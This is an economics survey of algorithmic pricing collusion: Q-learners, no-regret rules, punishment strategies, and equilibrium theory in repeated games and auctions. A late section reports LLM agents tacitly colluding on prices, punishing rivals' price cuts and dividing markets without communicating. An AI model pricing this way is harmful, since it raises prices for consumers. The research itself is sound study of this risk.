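Computer scientists often judge a learning rule by its regret. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) defines regret as the difference between what the best single action in hindsight would have earned and what the learner earned. Under a no-regret rule, average regret per round approaches zero, whatever the rival does.

The learners that end up with high prices have high regret. Two bidders who both stay at 0.30 each earn 0.35 a round on average, but either would have earned 0.65 by always bidding 0.35 against the same rival bids, so each has a regret of 0.30 a round. The two UCB sellers who settle on the high price each earn 4 a round instead of 6, a regret of 2. Hartline shows that every deterministic rule has high regret against some opponents, because an opponent who can predict the rule's next action can always make that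 action the wrong one.

Exponential weights, a simple no-regret rule, scores each action by what it would have earned in all past rounds and chooses actions with higher scores more often. Learners who see only their own payoffs can use a variant called Exp3, which divides each payoff by the probability of choosing the action that earned it. If such a learner bids 0.35 with a probability of 1% and earns 0.65, it records 65 for that bid, and it records 0 for the bid in rounds when it chooses something else. The recorded values still average 0.65, even though the learner rarely tries the bid. In their survey, Banchio and Skrzypacz identify the lack of any such correction as the flaw in asynchronous Q-learning, where estimates for rarely used actions stay out of date for too long.

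Both rules are mean-based, meaning they seldom choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove that mean-based learners converge to the static equilibrium in repeated price competition. The first-price auction gives an idea of why. A bid of 0.05 can win only in a tie with another 0.05, and then earns 0.475 on average, whereas 0.10 would earn 0.90 against that bid. Against any other bid, 0.10 does at least as well as 0.05, so learners tend to abandon 0.05. Once they have, 0.15 has the same advantage over 0.10, and so on almost to the top of the grid.

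The proof relies on the structure of price competition as well as on low regret. In general, no-regret learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a broader category than the static equilibrium that can include outcomes worse for consumers. A rival can also exploit a mean-based learner, because old results keep influencing the learner's choices. In an example Hartline gives, the rival plays one action for the first half of the game and another for the second, and earns about 1 a round. If it committed to a fixed mix of actions, it could earn no more than 0.

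### Trial and error in quantities

An older rule needs even less information than Q-learning. In *Through Trial and Error to Collusion* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler study firms that change their output by one step in every round. A firm continues in the same direction if its profit has just risen and reverses if it has fallen. They show that this rule, which they call "win-continue, lose-reverse", leads to the output that maximises joint profit in Cournot markets.

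In the quantity market from earlier, the price is 1 minus total output, and each firm produces 1/3 in the static equilibrium. If one firm raises its output by 0.01 while the other cuts by 0.01, the price stays the same, so the first firm earns more and continues, while the second earns less and reverses. Both are now expanding, so the price falls, both earn less and both reverse. From then on they cut output together, and each cut raises both firms' profits until each produces about 1/4, half the monopoly output. Below that level, further cuts lower their profits, so they turn back and stay close to it.

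Each firm treats its own change in output as the cause of its change in profit, although most of the gain comes from the rival's simultaneous cut. If the firms took turns adjusting their output, the same rule would correctly measure the effect of each firm's own change. It would then lead each firm towards its best reply and the market towards Cournot output. Conjeaud and colleagues likewise find that Q-learners price more competitively when they have to take turns.

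### What the competitive rules have in common

In games with a single static equilibrium, the two groups differ in whether the rule assigns correct values to the actions it didn't take, given what the rival did.

| Learning rule | What its value for an untaken action reflects | Result with identical learners |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous Q-learning | What the action earned when last tried | High prices or low first-price bids, often for a very long time |
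| Synchronous Q-learning | What it would have earned against the rival's latest action | Static equilibrium |
| UCB without noise | What it earned when both sellers chose it | High prices |
| Demand estimate without rivals, fading experiments | A slope distorted by the rival's price changes | Often above the static equilibrium |
| Demand estimate without rivals, steady independent experiments | A nearly correct slope | Static equilibrium |
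| Mean-based no-regret rules | What it would have earned, at least on average | Static equilibrium in price competition |
| Win-continue, lose-reverse | The effect of both firms' changes together | Near the joint-profit maximum |

A program can value its actions correctly without observing its rivals. Exp3 and sellers who keep experimenting independently use only their own results, and both can still reach the static equilibrium. More experimentation is not always enough, however. When a seller's experiments coincide with a rival's, they measure the effect of both price changes together rather than the effect of its own, and random trials of bad prices can inflate a Q-learner's estimates again.

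Hartline similarly attributes high prices among memoryless learners to statistical mistakes and treats learned strategies of reward and punishment separately. Measuring regret alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, because firms in a grim-trigger equilibrium also have high regret. Either firm would have earned more by undercutting if its rival's prices had stayed the same. Both know exactly what undercutting would earn in the current round, but they don't do it because the rival's later prices would change. A memoryless learner can't take that response into account, so correcting its estimates removes its reason to keep prices high. The same correction wouldn't remove the threat of punishment in a grim-trigger equilibrium.

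## Learners that remember recent play: punishment or its appearance

A learner can take its rival's later responses into account if it keeps separate estimates for different recent histories. The information on which it bases its choice is called the state. In most pricing studies, the state consists of the prices that all sellers charged in the last round, so a learner can charge one price after a round of high prices and another after its rival has undercut it.

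### Last round's prices as the state

For each state s and price p, the learner stores an estimate Q(s, p) of the total discounted profit from charging p in that state and the highest-rated price in every later one. After each round it revises one estimate:

Q(s, p) ← (1−α)Q(s, p) + α[payoff + γ × highest estimate in the next state].

A learner that remembers recent play adds a future value that depends on the next state, and so on the prices just charged, whereas a memoryless learner adds the same future value whatever it has just done. Suppose sellers A and B have settled on the high price in Harrington's game, and B responds to an undercut with several rounds of low prices. If A undercuts, it earns 6 instead of 4, but the next state is "A low, B high", after which A earns little for a while. A's estimate of the value of undercutting comes to include this loss, even though A has no information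 about B's rule.

This game has only four states, but a table that covers them can include a threat. A learner that prices high after both sellers priced high, and low in the other three states, is playing grim trigger, because its own low price keeps the market from ever returning to the state where both priced high. In the auction example, last round's bids show who won, so a learner could also follow the rule that the last winner yields. One round of memory is therefore enough for shared punishment or turn-taking, if learning leads to either.

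### High prices and a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that learners can learn to punish. In their market, two sellers of different products each choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range that starts just below the static equilibrium price of about 1.47 and ends just above the monopoly price of about 1.93. With 225 possible states and 15 prices, each learner has 3,375 estimates and revises one per round. The learners use a γ of 0.95. They choose at random at first, then explore less and less until they practically stop.

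Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. They ended a simulation when neither learner's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the middle of their range of settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average. Profits rose, on average, between 70% and 90% of the way from the static equilibrium to the monopoly level, depending on the settings. With the settings they studied most closely, the figure was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

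To find out what kept prices high, they forced one seller to undercut for a single round and then let both follow their learned rules. The other seller cut its price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The forced cut reduced the undercutting seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of runs.

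The learners never learned grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that a seller who experiments would soon set off the punishment by accident, and both sellers would then be stuck in it. The learned pattern is closer to Abreu's stick and carrot, but the punishment is milder than it could be and prices recover gradually.

Calvano and colleagues also checked whether each learner's final rule was a best reply to the other's. In about half the runs, both learners were playing best replies at the prices they reached, and the average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2% of profit. The learners very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires best replies in all 225 states.

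### A longer deviation can still pay

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of learners in the same market for two million rounds each. They then switched off learning and exploration and examined the final tables. The pairs behaved much as Calvano and colleagues had described. After a forced undercut, the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%.

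This test makes the seller return to its learned rule immediately after the undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each seller's best plan if its partner's table never changed. They used dynamic programming, which finds the most profitable choice in every state, taking into account the states that could follow. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than continuing to collude. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

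In Harrington's game, a single undercut can be unprofitable even when keeping the price low is profitable. Suppose B prices low for one round whenever A has just undercut it, and high otherwise. If A undercuts once and then returns to the high price, it earns 6, then 1, then 4 in every later round. This is worse than a steady 4 if γ is above 2/3. If A keeps its price low instead, it earns 6 and 2 alternately, which is worth more than a steady 4 at any γ below 1. B's punishment can make undercutting unprofitable only if A raises its price while B is punishing.

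The one-shot deviation principle lets economists test one change at a time, but only if they do so after every history. In the example, A's mistake is to price high during the punishment, so a test that covers only rounds in which both sellers price high would miss it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues' equilibrium test had this limitation. If they are right, the finding that half of the runs were in equilibrium doesn't conflict with their own finding that just one pair was, because the two tests cover different deviations.

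Their training also differed from the original in that they restarted each market from random prices every 10,000 rounds and stopped after two million rounds, whether or not the learners had settled. To check whether this mattered, they trained five more pairs without restarts until the learners met the original stopping rule. A single undercut was unprofitable in all five, and the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Longer training therefore seems to remove some but not all of the profitable deviations, though five pairs are too few to show how large the remaining gain usually is.

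Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the missed profits to the way exploration fades. The learners often visit the states around their usual prices, but in other states they have tried many prices only a few times. Their estimates for those states are poor, and once prices settle, the learners explore too little to correct them. As with memoryless learners, high prices survive partly because neither seller has learned how much a better plan would earn.

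### Whether the response is a threat

If the rival's price cut is a punishment for undercutting, one might expect a price increase to produce a different response. Epivent and Lambin found that price wars in the same market follow increases as well as cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one seller to charge the monopoly price for a round. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had after an undercut.

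They also traced where each pair would go from each of the 225 states. In 914 pairs, every state eventually led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. These pairs would return to high prices from any state, so their return after an undercut is not a special response to undercutting. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, in about 14 rounds, compared with 99% of trials and about five rounds for trained pairs.

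However, some genuine equilibria would produce the same results. Suppose both sellers price low for one round whenever their last prices differed, and price high otherwise. Their response doesn't depend on who changed price or in which direction, and they return to high prices from every state. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in games where one round of low prices costs a seller more than an undercut gains. Abreu's penal codes likewise allow the same punishment for every kind of deviation. These two tests therefore don't show that the learners lack a threat. The profitable longer plans are stronger evidence, because they show that the response often fails to deter deviations.

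In another test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each learner with a grim-trigger opponent that started at a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of the learners undercut it and set off permanent low prices. They conclude that the learners have no working model of their opponent. But an equilibrium strategy only has to be a best reply to the rival's actual strategy, and these learners had trained with partners who always returned to high prices. The test shows that a learner's rule doesn't adapt to a harsher opponent, but it doesn't measure how well the rule works against the partner it trained with.

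The same caution applies when learners change partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different runs without letting them learn any further. The sellers' average price fell from 67% of the way between the static equilibrium and the monopoly price to 13%. It fell just as much when the newly matched sellers had settled on the same price with their old partners, so the fall came from how they responded to each other when prices changed.

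Calvano and colleagues had tried this with learning switched on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Software trained before use would therefore not be able to collude immediately with a rival it had not trained with, but it might learn to do so much sooner than untrained software.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute the fall to overfitting, in which a program learns details of its training conditions that don't hold elsewhere. They found that high prices carried over to new partners if each learner could see only its own last price. Such a learner can't tell whether its rival has undercut it, so it can't punish undercutting. The high prices that survived a change of partner therefore didn't depend on threats. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that firms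 could make collusion more robust by coordinating on the broad design of their algorithms.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, see "no immediate reason for alarm" in the simulations. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they show that a pair of rules can produce the whole pattern (a price cut by the rival, a return to high prices and a loss for the seller who undercut) without being an equilibrium or a scheme of reward and punishment. A conclusive test would have to cover every deviation by either seller. They carried it out for markets with two prices, and the dynamic programming described above extends it to 15.

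The version of *Artificial Collusion* in *Management Science* also finds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth only 0.6% of the same profit today, whereas the learners in Calvano and colleagues' simulations took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A firm with that discount factor would have no reason to go through the learning period for the collusion that follows. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that time is an open issue, but point out that profits start to rise long before the learners settle and that firms can train software in advance.

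### The case for genuine punishment

Several results are hard to explain if the learners merely drift back to their old prices. After a small forced undercut, both sellers cut their prices below the level of the undercut before returning. The seller that made the undercut does this even though its rival's last price was still high, so its table already reflects the rival's response. Across learning rates and exploration speeds, the correlation between the harshness of punishments and profits was 76%.

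Collusion also weakened when the conditions for a threat were missing. The profit gain fell from over 80% to 16% as Calvano and colleagues reduced γ to 0.35. Without memory, the gain was barely larger than the gaps between the available prices could explain. By contrast, memoryless learners in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction bid low, perhaps partly because they explored far less. In Calvano and colleagues' market, at least, large gains required both memory and concern for the future.

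Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the forced price cut with a stricter benchmark, a seller that cares only about current profit. Such a seller lowers its price by between 0.29 and 0.44 for each unit of its rival's cut. The Q-learners lowered theirs by 1.3, much more than competition alone would explain, and the undercut lost money. In a simulated financial market, by contrast, Q-learners reduced their trading by 86% of the distance from the competitive level to the cartel level without responding to each other at all. A forced deviation was profitable there, so the test can distinguish the two cases.

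Calvano and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that such prices are genuinely collusive, unlike the "spurious" high prices of learners that have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that retaliation genuinely deters a one-round undercut, but they call the deterrence incomplete because it is spurious for the best deviation. The learners fail both parts of their definition of a punishment scheme. The response deters only simple deviations, and carrying it out usually isn't optimal, because the learners very rarely play best replies in all states.

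How much this matters depends on who might deviate. A seller could collect the 17.5% only by learning how its rival responds in many states while the rival's software stayed the same. Two simple learners may keep colluding for a long time because neither learns this. A firm with better software might learn it, which would end the collusion or force the rival to retrain its software.

### From defection to cooperation in self-play

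Simulations can't establish that learners will reach a strategy with punishment, but a proof now exists for a simple case. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who each remember the last round. In self-play, both use the same table of estimates, with their own last action listed first. Tit-for-tat isn't stable under this kind of learning, and only three symmetric rules are: always defecting, grim trigger and a rule that biologists call Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift".

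Pavlov players cooperate if they both did the same thing in the last round, and defect if they did different things. This is the rule with one round of punishment described earlier. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

γ > (payoff from defecting alone − payoff from mutual cooperation)/(payoff from mutual cooperation − payoff from mutual defection).

In Harrington's game the right side is 2/2 = 1, so Pavlov is never an equilibrium there. In the investment game it is (2−g)/(2g−2), or 0.125 when g is 1.8, so even fairly impatient players can sustain Pavlov. Pavlov is also strongly symmetric, because both players take the same action after every history.

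Bertrand and colleagues first assume that the players never explore. They start by always defecting, with estimates for cooperation that are optimistic but within certain limits. With g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, a player earns 2 from mutual defection and 3.6 from mutual cooperation, and learning goes through three stages:

1. Both players defect in every round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2/(1−0.6) = 5. If their estimate for cooperating in that state is above 5, they eventually try cooperating.
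2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Defecting after mutual cooperation earns 2, then 3.6, then 2 and so on, which is worth 6.5. If their estimate for cooperating again is above 6.5, they eventually switch to that.
3. Both now cooperate in every round, which is worth 3.6/(1−0.6) = 9. As long as their estimate for cooperating started below 9, it rises towards that value and they keep cooperating.

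The players have then reached Pavlov. But in this version of the proof, they always act alike, so neither has ever defected while the other cooperated. Their rule to defect in that situation is left over from the initial table. They have learned when to cooperate, but not that punishment is needed or that it works.

A second theorem covers players who explore. They encounter one-sided defections and update their estimates for what follows, but they still move from constant defection to Pavlov if the learning rate is small enough and the starting estimates are suitable. The players in the theorem share a single table of estimates, which competing firms normally wouldn't do. Bertrand and colleagues observed the same change in simulations with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network.

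The November 2026 version of *Learning to Charge More* drops the shared table and allows any number of firms and prices. Its firms start with estimates of zero and explore for a limited time. With some probability, they all charge the same high price throughout that period. They never try undercutting, so they never learn that it pays, and they keep charging the high price when exploration ends. The paper calculates a lower limit for this probability. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration can decide whether firms end up charging the high price or the competitive one. Depending on their other estimates, the firms may have learned grim trigger, or a rule under which prices rise step by step, or a high price with no punishment behind it.

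In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learner learned a simple punishment rule. It charged the monopoly price after both firms had done so, and punished a deviation with one round at the static equilibrium price. The paper notes that a firm could just as well program this rule directly.

### Whether learners take turns

Calvano and colleagues' learners were identical at the start, but they usually didn't end up behaving identically.

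| Final prices | Share of runs | Average profit gain | Share of these runs in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and equal | 28% | 87% | 69% |
| Constant but unequal | 37% | 86% | 66% |
| Cycle of two rounds | 24% | 85% | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 79% | 3% |

Few of these arrangements resemble bid rotation. When prices are constant but unequal, the same seller always has the lower price. Calvano and colleagues think the two-round cycles may be movements around a price missing from the grid, and the longer ones may reflect difficulty in coordinating. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had sellers set prices one after the other. When he gave them more prices to choose from, they increasingly ended in asymmetric price cycles above the competitive level. These cycles show that learners can settle into unequal behaviour, but the simulation's design set the order of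 moves.

The market also gives the learners little reason to take turns. The products differ, so some customers prefer each seller's version, and the sellers together earn most when both charge the monopoly price in every round. If they took turns pricing themselves out of the market, some customers would buy nothing when their preferred seller sat out. In an auction for a single object, the bidders lose little or nothing by letting one of them win each time. The simulations rarely produce turn-taking, but this is therefore weak evidence about what learners with memory would do in the auction example.

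Unequal costs make it harder to divide the profit. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) had pairs of Q-learners choose quantities of an identical good and gave one learner in each pair lower costs. Total profit would be highest if the low-cost firm produced everything, but the other firm would then earn nothing. The researchers compared the results with several possible arrangements, including one in which the firms take turns as monopolist.

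With equal costs, the two firms together earned about 1,275, compared with 1,152 in the static equilibrium and 1,296 under monopoly. With unequal costs, the division that best described the results was equal relative gains, under which each firm earns the same multiple of what it would get if the two failed to cooperate. Taking turns described the profits much less well.

The poor fit is not surprising, because the low-cost firm would have earned less by taking equal turns than in the static equilibrium. When the firms' unit costs were closest, at 16 and 22, the low-cost firm would have earned about 1,406 a round as a monopolist. Taking every second turn would therefore have earned it an average of 703 a round, compared with 729 in the static equilibrium. This loss grows as the costs move further apart. With equal costs, turn-taking would be more profitable than the static equilibrium, but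 each firm would earn the same average profit by producing half the monopoly output every round, so we can't tell from average profits which of the two the firms were doing.

Learners don't always favour the more efficient firm this much. In Calvano and colleagues' market, when one seller's cost was half the other's, the high-cost seller gained proportionally more from collusion. The ratio of its profit to its static-equilibrium profit was 27% higher than the same ratio for the low-cost seller.

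Martin and colleagues' results support the view that memory matters. Without it, the firms ended up very close to the static equilibrium. In more than 60% of the runs with memory, neither firm could gain from a one-round deviation. But this test is again limited, because some of these firms may have been able to gain by deviating for longer.

### Language models with a written history

Language models instead get their history from the prompt, which in each round lists past prices and profits, usually with notes the model wrote earlier, and asks for a new price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues (2024) placed GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that these agents quickly reached prices above the static equilibrium, that their prices depended on small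 differences in wording, and that their notes mentioned the risk of price wars.

Notes and price records are poor evidence of punishment, however. A seller's price may follow its rival's last price because that is the most profitable response now. Tran and Yu found this pattern even in a model they had told to consider only current profit. They therefore forced price cuts on language models too. Of the models that had no instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars but never started one.

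Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, and what the models learned depended on their training partner. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup near the competitive level and ignored their rival, unlike the Q-learners in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. Models trained against a tit-for-tat rival learned to keep prices high to avoid retaliation, but never retaliated themselves. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts.

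Tran and Yu then paired each of the last two kinds with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, neither seller responded to a forced 10% price cut, and the cut was profitable. In the second, the other seller matched the cut and made it unprofitable, but only in four of nine training runs. An outsider who saw only prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart.

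Language models from different companies do take on different roles. Lee put four inexpensive models in a market with four sellers. Markets with only Claude or only Gemini agents earned 79% and 72% of the possible gain from collusion, while those with only DeepSeek agents earned 24%. Markets with only GPT agents gained nothing, mostly because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. In mixed markets, Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, and the others priced slightly below it. Gemini therefore led prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek.

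These roles are asymmetric, but they come from the models' habits, and the models don't take turns in them. Retaliation doesn't seem to maintain the roles either. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to only 18%. Mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion in Lee's markets. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) likewise found that sellers using different models were not always less prone to collude.

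Language models have also divided markets between them. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and co-authors in which two firms with different costs sold two products. Each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, without communicating. This asymmetric arrangement resembles the division of milk contracts among cartel members, but the difference in costs made it clear which firm should take which product, whereas identical bidders have no such difference to settle who should win first.

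Replacing a partner disrupts language models much as it does Q-learners. In a pilot experiment for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), GPT-6-Luna agents reached collusive prices in three of five markets. When both agents remained, prices stayed collusive in all of the next 30 rounds, counted across the three markets. Prices were collusive in only nine of 30 rounds when a new agent replaced one of them, and in one of 30 when both were new. But replacement didn't restore competition, because the new agents started with prices above the monopoly level.

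The evidence on bidding is thinner. Fish and colleagues also used language models in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction, and told each bidder after every round whether it had won and what the lowest winning bid would have been, which is enough information for a bidder to yield after a win. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two bidders lowered their bids together until they reached the best joint outcome. However, their prompt included instructions to aim for low bids, signal their intention and punish a rival who took advantage, so they didn't have to discover collusion themselves.

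*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* comes closer to testing discovery. Its bidders play a repeated Dutch auction in which they decide, without communicating, when to accept a platform's payout offer. Small groups obtained more than the competitive payout, and this advantage disappeared as the number of bidders grew, as repeated-game theory predicts. Some models coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, and others waited for a better offer. Bidders using either strategy hold out together, without any of them having to give up a turn so that another can win.

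## Does equilibrium theory fail to predict learners? The argument and the objections

Banchio and Skrzypacz conclude that the equilibrium theory of repeated games "is not good at predicting" how their learners bid. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Repeated-game theory makes collusion about equally easy in the two auction formats if the bidders act alike, and much easier in the second-price auction if they take turns.
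2. Static equilibrium theory predicts competition in both formats, because the learners keep no record of past auctions.
3. The learners colluded in the first-price auction and competed in the second-price auction.
4. Neither theory therefore predicts what the learners do.

### Whether easier collusion is more likely

The learners' discount factor of 0.99 is high enough for the folk theorem to allow either simulated revenue, 0.24 or 0.95, in both formats. The simulations therefore don't contradict repeated-game theory, which makes no prediction about which revenue will occur. The ranking in the first premise comes from the added assumption that collusion is more likely where the critical discount factor is lower.

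Economists have tested this assumption on people. In a typical experiment, two volunteers play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a computer randomly determines whether the game continues. The probability of another round serves as γ.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 such studies with 2,415 participants. It rescales the payoffs so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. Two numbers then describe any prisoner's dilemma: the extra gain g from defecting against a cooperator, and the loss ℓ from cooperating against a defector. In Harrington's game of low and high prices, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5.

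The critical discount factor is g/(1+g), which doesn't depend on ℓ. In equilibrium, each player is certain what the other will do, so neither worries about cooperating alone. Real players can't be certain, so ℓ matters to them.

A simple way to measure this risk is to suppose that the other player uses either grim trigger or permanent defection. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice when both are equally likely, which requires

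γ ≥ (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ).

For Harrington's game this gives 0.6, compared with a critical discount factor of 0.5. A finer measure is the lowest probability of facing grim trigger at which it pays to use grim trigger oneself:

(1−γ)ℓ/[1 − (1−γ)(1+g−ℓ)].

In Harrington's game at γ = 0.75, this probability is 0.2. If a firm that was undercut lost 5 instead of earning 1, the required probability would rise to 0.64, while the critical discount factor would still be 0.5.

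Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter critical discount factor from a set of axioms and found that it predicted cooperation well in an experiment. Very few participants cooperated in the treatment with g = 1, ℓ = 8 and γ = 0.75, although γ was well above the minimum at which cooperation is an equilibrium. To prefer cooperating, a player in that treatment would need to be 80% sure of facing grim trigger.

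In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, and varied γ and the payoff from mutual cooperation.

| γ | Payoff from mutual cooperation | γ minus the critical discount factor | Required probability of facing grim trigger | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | −0.22 | Never worthwhile | 10% |
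| 0.50 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 85% |

The margin over the critical discount factor puts two pairs of neighbouring rows in the wrong order. The required probability is the better guide because it orders one of these pairs correctly (the rows with 39% and 61% cooperation), though it still gets the other wrong.

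Equilibrium theory predicted behaviour well where it rules out cooperation. In the one treatment where cooperation is not an equilibrium, cooperation fell from 29% in the early games to about 5% in the late ones. But we can predict much less from knowing that cooperation is an equilibrium. In the pooled data, by the seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation was an equilibrium, and 56% did when it was also risk dominant. These averages include treatments in which hardly anyone cooperated.

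So even for people, the critical discount factor is a poor measure of how likely collusion is, and the first premise attributes a ranking to repeated-game theory that the theory doesn't imply. Replacing the critical discount factor with a measure of strategic risk wouldn't justify the ranking. Suppose a bidder chooses between grim trigger at 0.05 and always bidding 0.95. A bidder who tries to collude with a rival who always bids 0.95 loses only 0.025, once, while successful collusion gains 0.45 in every round. At γ = 0.99, grim trigger is worthwhile in either format if the rival is even 0.06% likely to use it. A forecaster who relied on strategic risk would therefore have expected collusion in both auctions.

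Memoryless learners also respond to different features of the game. In these terms, Waltman and Kaymak's condition for cooperation between Q-learners that avoid bad actions is that ℓ is below 1/2. This condition depends only on the loss from cooperating alone, whereas the only payoff used in the critical discount factor is the gain from defecting.

### Whether the learners really depart from static theory

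The second premise assumes that a bidder without memory must make the same bid whatever has happened. The static equilibrium would be the right prediction if both bidders had to choose one bid for ever, but Q-learners' bids depend on their own past payoffs.

Static theory also predicts the second-price result exactly, and it correctly predicts that low first-price bids can't be permanent while the learners keep experimenting. Xu and Zhao's theorem shows that the static equilibrium is the long-run outcome in both formats as exploration becomes rare. A defender of static theory can therefore argue that the first-price learners hadn't finished learning. That reply is fair in theory but less useful to an auctioneer, who might wait decades for bids to reach the predicted level.

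The third premise is accurate for the learners that Banchio and Skrzypacz studied, but many others behave differently. Q-learners that see the rival's bid compete in the first-price auction, and so do mean-based learners. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a proof by Deng and co-authors that mean-based learners reach a static equilibrium in first-price auctions when at least two bidders share the highest value, as they do in the example. A later proof covers learners that use gradient ascent, moving their bids in whatever direction raises profit.

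Bichler and colleagues point out that most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, although there is little evidence that sellers commonly use it to set prices. They also cite simulations of price competition in which Q-learners with enough random exploration did not collude.

A single kind of learner that colludes is enough to refute the claim that all learners reach the static equilibrium within a realistic time, but it doesn't show that learners in general depart from that equilibrium.

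### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

A deeper objection is that Banchio and Skrzypacz compared their learners with the wrong kind of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires each player to be right about what the others would do in every situation that matters for their choice, but learners have information only about what they have experienced.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies a weaker requirement. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to their beliefs, and those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens in play, but they can be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently.

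Suppose that both firms in Harrington's game run software that always charges the high price, but each believes that the other's software is a grim trigger, so neither undercuts. Both see high prices in every round, as they expected. Either firm could undercut in every round and earn 6 instead of 4, but it will never find out unless it tries. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

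Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that Q-learners with a record of past prices reach something like a self-confirming equilibrium. This reading, which they call "an interpretation, not a theorem", would explain why their sellers missed plans that would have earned 17.5% more on average. They also connect it to Banchio and Mantegazza's work. They think the learners' linked estimates bring prices to a high level, and the self-confirming equilibrium is what remains once exploration stops. The fit isn't exact, because these learners' mistaken estimates came partly from old and scarce evidence rather than from a complete lack of it.

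The idea needs a further adjustment for the memoryless bidders, who see only their own payoffs. Their beliefs can be wrong even about what the rival is actually doing, as long as their own results don't contradict those beliefs. Economists call this looser version a conjectural equilibrium. It distinguishes between the two auction formats, which neither theory in the original argument does.

Take two first-price bidders who both bid 0.30, so that each wins half the time. Bidder A could explain its results by supposing that B bids 0.25 in half the auctions and 0.95 in the other half. Under that belief, 0.30 is A's best bid:

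- A bid of 0.30 wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average.
- A bid of 0.35 wins no more often and earns 0.325.
- A bid of 0.25 wins a quarter of the time, in ties, and earns about 0.19.
- A bid of 0.95 earns about 0.04.

B can hold the same mistaken belief about A, and neither ever sees a result that contradicts their belief. This reasoning works for every shared bid from 0.10 to 0.90. It fails at 0.05, because the lowest bid can win only in a tie. A bidder who wins half the time at 0.05 can infer that the rival always bids 0.05 too, and therefore that outbidding would be profitable.

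In the second-price auction, no belief can justify a shared bid below 0.95. A bidder who loses at 0.30 knows that the rival bid at least 0.30, and 0.95 would have earned more against any such bid. When the bidder wins, 0.95 would have earned at least as much, so only the static equilibrium is left. The same happens in the first-price auction if the auctioneer publishes the bids, because each bidder sees that the rival always bids 0.30. The one difference is that the first-price auction has a second static equilibrium at 0.90, which also remains.

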